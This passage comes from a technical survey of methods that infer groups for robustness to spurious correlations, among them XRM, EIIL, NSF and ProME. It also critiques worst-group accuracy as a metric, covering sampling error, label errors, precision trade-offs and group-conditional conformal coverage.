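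### Twin networks

Both methods depend on stopping the first model at the right time, and finding that time normally takes group labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that this defeats the purpose of inferring groups. In their comparison, an earlier method of this type reached 79% on Waterbirds with ideal stopping and 68% without it. Their own method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), is designed to make the first model more biased the longer it trains:

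1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one of two twin networks on each.
2. For each example, look at the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. If this twin predicts a class with probability p, replace the example's label with that class with probability (p − 1/C)·C/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
3. After training, assign an example to the minority environment if either twin's prediction differs from its original label.

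With two classes, the probability in step 2 is 2p − 1. If one twin assigns a 95% probability to "landbird" for a picture of a waterbird on land, the other twin's copy of the picture gets that label with a probability of 90%. Training on the label makes the second twin rely more on the background, which biases its predictions for the first twin's examples further. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber.

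Using the twin that has not trained on an example also prevents memorization from hiding a mistake. But a mislabeled picture can cause the same kind of confident mistake, so XRM may place label errors in the minority environment too.

XRM needs no group labels to choose settings. Pezeshki and colleagues select the pair of twins with the largest number of changed labels at the end of training. They also apply the rule in step 3 to validation data, which gives them inferred groups for tuning group DRO. They use the true groups only for the final test.

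On Waterbirds, group DRO with XRM's groups reaches an average worst-group accuracy of 86.1% over ten runs, compared with 88.0% with human-annotated groups and 71.7% with only the classes as groups. On CelebA, it reaches 88.5% with XRM's groups and 88.7% with human annotations. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the accuracies are 79.4% and 81.4%, so XRM recovers most of the benefit of the annotations.

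The comparison with other methods is less one-sided. BAM averages 79.8% on the same four benchmarks, also without group labels. When tuned without group labels, JTT averages 58.9%, and EIIL scores 64.5% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CelebA.

### Two criteria for inferred environments

An invariant learner may fail to remove a spurious correlation even when the data are split perfectly into majority and minority. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that it can succeed only if the inferred environments meet two criteria. They assume that the invariant and environmental features are independent given the label.

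- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the environmental features has the same relation to the label in every inferred environment, that function must not predict the label at all.
- **Label balance:** the ratio between the classes must be the same in every inferred environment.

A second environmental feature is enough to violate the first criterion. Suppose 1,000 digits each have a color that matches the label in 90% of cases and a small patch that matches it in 80%, and that the two are independent given the label. A reference model that uses only these features follows the color whenever they disagree, so its mistakes depend on color alone:

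| Inferred environment | Examples | Color matches label | Patch matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 100% | 80% |
| Minority | 100 | 0% | 80% |

The patch has the same relation to the label in both environments, so an invariant learner treats it as invariant. Group DRO would not help either, because the patch matches the label in 80% of the examples in each of the four groups formed by label and environment.

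Chen and colleagues tested this with digits that had both a color and a patch. When they chose settings using data like the training data, EIIL with IRM had a test accuracy of 50.6%, the same as ERM. An invariant classifier could have reached 75%. Replacing the inferred groups with the true majority and minority groups gave 50.7%, so mistakes in inferring the groups did not explain the low accuracy.

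Label balance holds in Waterbirds, which has 3.3 landbirds per waterbird in both the majority and the minority. It fails in CelebA, where there are 2.9 dark-haired people per blond person in the majority groups and 52 in the minority groups. Suppose a feature identifies hair color correctly in 90% of cases for both colors and both genders. Of the people it identifies as blond, about 75% really are blond in the majority environment and 15% in the minority environment. The feature therefore violates the IRM constraint, even though it describes the hair itself. A perfect feature would satisfy the constraint, since the figure would be 100% in both environments. Group DRO avoids this problem if the label is part of each group's definition.

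On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one of EIIL's environments and 0.17 in the other. Their alternative, SCILL, groups examples with similar reference predictions until the prediction no longer indicates the label within each group. It then reweights the classes so that their ratio is the same in every group. Used with IRM, SCILL raised test accuracy on the colored and patched digits from 50.6% to 62.5%. Its guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only environmental features.

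### If the reference model learns the invariant feature

That requirement fails on Colored MNIST when label noise is below 10%, because the digit then predicts the label better than the color does, and ERM learns the digit. EIIL then splits the data by whether the digit agrees with the label. By the four-group argument, this split maximizes the violation for the digit, so the invariant learner discards the digit when it should keep it. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that EIIL fails in this range while ERM does well. Between 10% and 20% noise, EIIL is better than ERM but worse than IRM with the original environments. With a reference model built to use only color, EIIL works well at every noise level tested.

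Pooled training data is not always enough to determine which feature is invariant. Pezeshki and colleagues describe two versions of Colored MNIST with equivalent pooled data. The invariant feature is the digit in one version and the color in the other. XRM performs well when the invariant feature is the harder one to learn, and ERM performs well when it is the easier one.

A weak bias can also leave little room to improve on ERM. Garg and colleagues tested a task in which the digit 8 is rare and the classifier has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, and their method for finding latent groups reached 93.7%.

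### Methods from 2025 and 2026

After a short first round of training, a neural classification tree divides each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. It then trains a separate output for each branch, and can repeat the division once. The branch with the highest output determines the class of a new image. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land.

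Garg and colleagues chose all settings without group labels, using the lowest validation accuracy among the groups formed by the tree in place of worst-group accuracy. During training, this substitute's rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. It was least reliable on the rare-digit task, where the first model is least biased and the correlation was only 0.43.

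Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances between features instead of a network's mistakes. Their method, NSF, compares each example with the average features of every class. An example that is closer to another class's average than to its own counts as a minority example. In their data model, the invariant feature is y and the environmental feature is Ba, where a agrees with y in a share ρ of cases. The rule then separates the groups when

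(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

B must exceed 1.05 when ρ = 0.95 and 1.58 when ρ = 0.7. If the environmental feature is weaker, the minority examples stay on the correct side, so the rule does not identify them.

NSF next estimates a center for each class without the spurious correlation by averaging the means of the class's two parts with equal weight. It learns to rescale the features so that examples move toward these centers, which shrinks features that vary with the background. Finally, it retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from the inferred majority and minority.

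The table compares worst-group accuracies. The figures for EIIL on CelebA and MultiNLI come from the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (2021) | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| JTT (2021) | No | 62.5% | 40.6% | – |
| EIIL with group DRO | Yes | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| XRM with group DRO (2024) | No | 86.1% | 88.5% | 72.8% |
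| NSF (2025) | No | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| Neural classification tree (2026) | No | 88.0% | 86.1% | – |

Li and colleagues state that NSF uses no group labels for training or validation, but they fit its rescaling on the validation set, which is balanced in Waterbirds. NSF can benefit from this balance without seeing the group labels used to create it, so its lead on Waterbirds may not carry over to data without a balanced validation set. Li and colleagues also list JTT's 86.7% as a result without validation group labels, although JTT needed those labels to reach it. This makes NSF's advantage over methods with the same information look smaller than it is.

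Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, still use validation labels but try to improve the inferred environments. They measure how much closer each training example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's, and split the data at the median of this margin. The same network then continues training with a penalty on differences between the two environments, so the split reflects the features the network is learning.

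Splitting the examples at the median margin gives two large environments, but they differ less than environments split by whether the attribute agrees with the label. If 5% of the examples belong to minority groups, those examples can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half, so the attribute still agrees with the label in at least 90% of that half.

ProME uses validation data with group labels to refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network and to select the best one. Its worst-group accuracy averages 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to labels. Refitting the last layer also helps ordinary ERM networks a great deal, so we can't tell from ProME's score alone how much the inferred environments contribute.

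## What worst-group accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Researchers have mostly tuned and ranked these methods by a single metric on a handful of benchmarks. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang and colleagues tested how far the results carry over to other data. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, texts, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best combination using three random seeds.

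### Four kinds of shift

In their formula for P(y | x), one factor depends on the attribute and another on the class. Either can change between training and test, which leads Yang and colleagues to distinguish four basic shifts:

| Shift | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value goes with one label | Most waterbirds are on water |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute value is rare for every label | Few birds of either kind are on water |
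| Class imbalance | A label is rare | There are few waterbirds |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute value is missing | No bird is on snow, but some test birds are |

Most real datasets combine several problems, such as a correlation between label and attribute and an imbalance between classes. Normalized mutual information measures the correlation. It is 0 if label and attribute are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The training counts give 0.67 for Waterbirds but 0.11 for CelebA, where only 15% of the people are blond. Drawing both classes equally often, without using the attribute, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. Some of the progress on CelebA therefore comes from handling class imbalance.

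### Progress on two of the four

In the main comparison, the algorithms had no attribute labels for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. The algorithms improved on ERM under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, had the highest average worst-group accuracy, at 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ERM. That gain comes entirely from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On the other eight, DFR was on average 0.6 points worse than ERM.

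Yang and colleagues then balanced the data separately for the feature layers and the last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points:

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

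The first column supports the view that ordinary training learns adequate features but weights them badly. The paper concludes that this view does not hold under attribute imbalance, though a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that results also conflict among benchmarks built for spurious correlations, with the best methods on one benchmark doing poorly on another. They argue that some of these benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully, and advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

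### Selecting a model by its weakest class

Many methods that train without group labels still need those labels to choose settings. Yang and colleagues looked for a selection rule that uses only class labels. They compared several rules with an oracle that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points each rule falls below the oracle, on average across six datasets and separately for two of them. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

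| Selection rule | Average | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest mean accuracy over classes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

The first rule is an excellent default when nobody has annotated the validation data. It works best when the weakest group belongs to the weakest class, as blond men do in CelebA, but it can miss large differences within a class. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so a model that is right for 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men has a class accuracy of 91.9%. A model that is right for 91% of blond women and 80% of blond men has a class accuracy of 90.4%. The rule would select the first model, although its accuracy on blond men is half that of the second.

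### A trade-off with precision

Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, the share of a group's examples that the classifier gets right. Precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, in a nearly linear relation. In medical diagnosis, a model with higher worst-group accuracy could find more of the sick patients in a neglected group but also raise many more false alarms.

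For example, suppose two classifiers are tested on data with CelebA's class proportions. The first is right for 80% of blond people and 98% of dark-haired people, whatever their gender, and the second is right for 92% of both. The second has higher worst-group accuracy, 92% compared with 80%. But its precision for the label "blond" is only 67%, compared with 88% for the first, because it makes more errors on dark-haired people, who are far more numerous.

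If both classes were equally common, the same change would raise the lowest precision from 83% to 92%, so the trade-off in this example depends on class imbalance in the test data. Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but their evidence is a correlation among trained models. A classifier with better features could improve on both measures.

### The sampling error of a minimum

The worst group is often also the smallest, so its accuracy is the least certain. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, or about 180 of the 19,962 test images. For a true accuracy p and n test examples, the standard error is

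√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.89 and n = 180, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.6 points in each direction. Many published improvements on CelebA are smaller than that. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise if both methods mostly misclassify the same ones, but a table of percentages does not show whether they do.

Repeating the training does not remove this error, because every run uses the same test images. In *Change is Hard*, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs. The standard error from having only 180 test images in the worst group is 3.7 points.

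Taking a minimum also biases the estimate downward. The lowest observed accuracy cannot be higher than the observed accuracy of the truly worst group, which is an estimate that is correct on average. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) calculate that, for groups with the same true value and the same standard error σ, the bias is about 0.56σ with two groups and 1.03σ with four. If only one of the groups is small enough to be noisy, as in CelebA, the bias is about 0.4σ, or 0.9 points.

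The bias almost disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the others'. Worst-group accuracy therefore understates the performance of successful robust methods, which bring the groups' accuracies close together, more than it understates that of ERM.

### Validation sets with two minority examples

Small groups cause even more trouble in validation, because researchers use the validation set to choose among many models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, simulated a project with little data. For four of their five image collections, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation examples in each minority group.

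A group with two examples can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model is right for 80% of a minority group and another for 50%, the worse model scores at least as well on two random examples from that group 44% of the time. Delzer and Bender call selection under these conditions "inherently unreliable".

A result from Delzer and Bender shows how unreliable worst-group accuracy can be. On portraits where a watermark was correlated with smiling, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by a clustering method, although only 20% of the examples in one inferred minority group belonged there. Less accurate labels should not help, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation groups.

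One of the tested methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need group labels for model selection. It alters each image until the classifier changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the class really changed, and the share of real changes is used to select the model. The method had the highest average accuracy over groups in six of nine cases. However, the expert in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, so the results do not show how well people would judge the changes.

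### More groups and more classes

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, compared ERM and eight robust methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and three benchmarks with more groups. Their results imply the following gaps between average and worst-group accuracy, in points:

| Dataset | Groups | Classes | ERM | Mean of the robust methods |
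|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 | 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 2 | 17.7 | 6.9 |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 2 | 39.6 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 4 | 36.8 | 13.0 |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 4 | 66.7 | 15.1 |

Joshi and colleagues report a gap of at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. The trend is the same, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the strength of the correlation.

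Some of the trend may come from chance variation in the test results. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If all sixteen groups had a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest observed accuracy would be almost 5 points below that on average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same general point about large numbers of groups and proposes a measure based on the M weakest groups instead of one. In its most diverse setting, selecting models by the three weakest groups almost always gave fairer results.

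Settings also become harder to choose, because few suit every group. On all five datasets, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave, and the gap was larger on datasets with more groups or classes. On UrbanCars, choosing carefully among 16 random combinations of settings improved on earlier published results by 23% on average. Differences between methods may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly each was tuned.

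The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and average accuracy was stronger with more classes. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but SpuCoAnimals has more classes. Across methods, the two accuracies were almost uncorrelated on UrbanCars and strongly negatively correlated on SpuCoAnimals.

Methods that infer groups take about 100 times as much compute to tune, according to Joshi and colleagues, because every combination of settings requires new groups and a new model. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups against a labeled validation set. The accuracy of the groups correlated well with the final worst-group accuracy.

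### Attributes that nobody listed

Worst-group accuracy covers only the attributes that someone has annotated. Ye and colleagues note that hospital tags, stripes and medical devices in a collection of chest X-rays might each correlate with the diagnosis. They warn that a model may start relying on one of these while training reduces its reliance on the annotated attribute.

Delzer and Bender came across two such correlations by accident. In their tissue images, a black bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, and in a sample of CelebA, background color seemed to correlate with blond hair. They could not measure accuracy on the corresponding groups because neither attribute had labels.

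Adding attributes splits the groups into smaller ones, which can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it if the test examples stay the same. For example, a group of 1,000 examples with 90% accuracy might consist of 900 examples with 95% accuracy and 100 with 45%. Splitting it would lower the worst-group accuracy to at most 45% without any change in the classifier. If every example were its own group, any classifier that made a single mistake would score 0%. Worst-group accuracies are therefore comparable only when the groups are the same.

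For data with several attributes, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) computes the lowest group accuracy for each attribute separately and averages the results. This keeps the groups large, but the average can exceed the accuracy of the worst group. For example, minimums of 90% for one attribute and 50% for another average to 70%.

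### Errors in the labels

Label errors in standard datasets matter more for small groups than for large ones. Delzer and Bender note that researchers have documented inconsistent and inaccurate attribute labels in CelebA. Waterbirds also has faulty labels, and Jo and colleagues tested their method on both the original and a corrected version. Octadion and colleagues note that CelebA's gender label records what other people concluded from a photograph rather than how the person identifies.

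Even a very low rate of labeling errors in a large group can seriously distort the accuracy measured on a small one. Suppose annotators had mislabeled 0.5% of CelebA's dark-haired men as blond. About 330 of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set would then have dark hair. With the same error rate in the test set, a perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of only about 76% on this group.

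### Average-group and bias-conflicting accuracy

Ye and colleagues describe two alternatives that use the same groups. Average-group accuracy, also called adjusted accuracy, is the mean of the group accuracies with equal weights. Bias-conflicting accuracy is computed only on groups chosen in advance, usually the minority groups. The three measures can rank classifiers differently, as in this invented example:

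| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 88% | 70% |
| Landbirds on water | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97% | 82% | 76% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average-group accuracy | 86.5% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | 75% | 80% | 91% |

Classifier C has overcorrected and now does worst on a majority group, which bias-conflicting accuracy excludes. Delzer and Bender saw this happen when they applied DFR to a synthetic dataset and the weakest group changed from a minority to a majority group.

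Average-group accuracy is less noisy than worst-group accuracy, because the error from the smallest of four groups counts only a quarter as much. It is also smooth, which is why *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses it in a gradient-based theory. It correlated positively with worst-group accuracy in that paper's experiments, as Yang and colleagues also found in theirs.

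But average-group accuracy can also rise while worst-group accuracy falls. On the watermarked portraits, group DRO with true labels raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. Each test group had 4,850 images, so sampling error cannot explain the fall.

### Coverage of the worst group

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of labels, such as "waterbird or landbird", instead of one label. The coverage of these prediction sets is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label. Conformal prediction produces such sets from an existing classifier:

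1. Take labeled examples that the classifier did not train on. Give each one a score that is higher the less the classifier favors the correct label.
2. Choose a threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and include those that do not exceed the threshold.

If new inputs resemble the examples from step 1, coverage is about 90% averaged over all inputs, but it is not guaranteed for each group. Octadion and colleagues found that an ordinary last layer on CLIP features covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group makes up 2.5% of the data, so its low coverage reduces overall coverage by only about one point.

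They then gave each group its own threshold. The correct label of a new input is unknown, so the procedure compares each possible label with the threshold of the group that the input would belong to if that label were correct. This requires the attribute of the new input but no retraining. The table gives worst-group coverage on Waterbirds for ERM with four pretrained networks, and the difference between the best and worst of the training methods tested:

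| Network | ERM, shared threshold | ERM, group thresholds | Difference between methods, shared | Difference between methods, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |

Group thresholds closed most of the gap under every training method. The remaining shortfall from 90% comes mainly from taking a minimum over noisy groups. In a simulation where every group had valid coverage, the expected minimum on Waterbirds was 87.0%, compared with the observed average of 86.6%.

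The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Group thresholds give each group about 90% coverage by construction, so the informative result is how badly a shared threshold can fail. Robust training also helped when the threshold was shared. On CLIP features, DFR reached 85.0%, almost the same as ERM with group thresholds.

The improvement in coverage also came with larger prediction sets. On CLIP features, the worst group's average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. With only two classes, a set containing both labels is always correct but uninformative. The classifier is no more accurate than before, so high coverage cannot replace worst-group accuracy. Octadion and colleagues also cite experiments in which people used prediction sets to make decisions. In those experiments, equal coverage led to more unequal outcomes because the sets differed more in size.

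Group thresholds still need attribute information, but a model can predict the attribute from the features. With predicted attributes, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of the result with true attributes in 30 of 34 combinations of network, dataset and training method. Predicting a trait such as a person's gender raises privacy concerns, and Octadion and colleagues advise against using such predictions in decisions about that person.

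### The case for a simple floor

Worst-group accuracy remains useful because it is simple to interpret. A model's accuracy on any mixture of the listed groups is at least as high as its worst-group accuracy, and the metric doesn't require deciding how much one group's errors matter compared with another's. Wang and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, arguing that the weakest group determines whether a model is usable.

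Ye and colleagues question whether worst-group accuracy is a good training objective, because many methods raise it by lowering average accuracy, and a background can provide useful context. The objection is strong if the group proportions are known and stable. If they are unknown, calculating average accuracy requires guessing them, which worst-group accuracy avoids.

Worst-group accuracy can also stop being a lower bound on accuracy if the distribution within a group changes, as happened with group DRO in the CelebA test with glasses. Jo and colleagues found the same weakness in progressive data expansion, which starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. It had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than their own method on the original data, but lost about 34.7% when they changed the distribution within the minority group.

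Even without such a change, the measured figure is only an estimate of the true worst-group accuracy. Group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA in 2019 came from about 180 photographs of blond men. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy on this group is at least about 85%.
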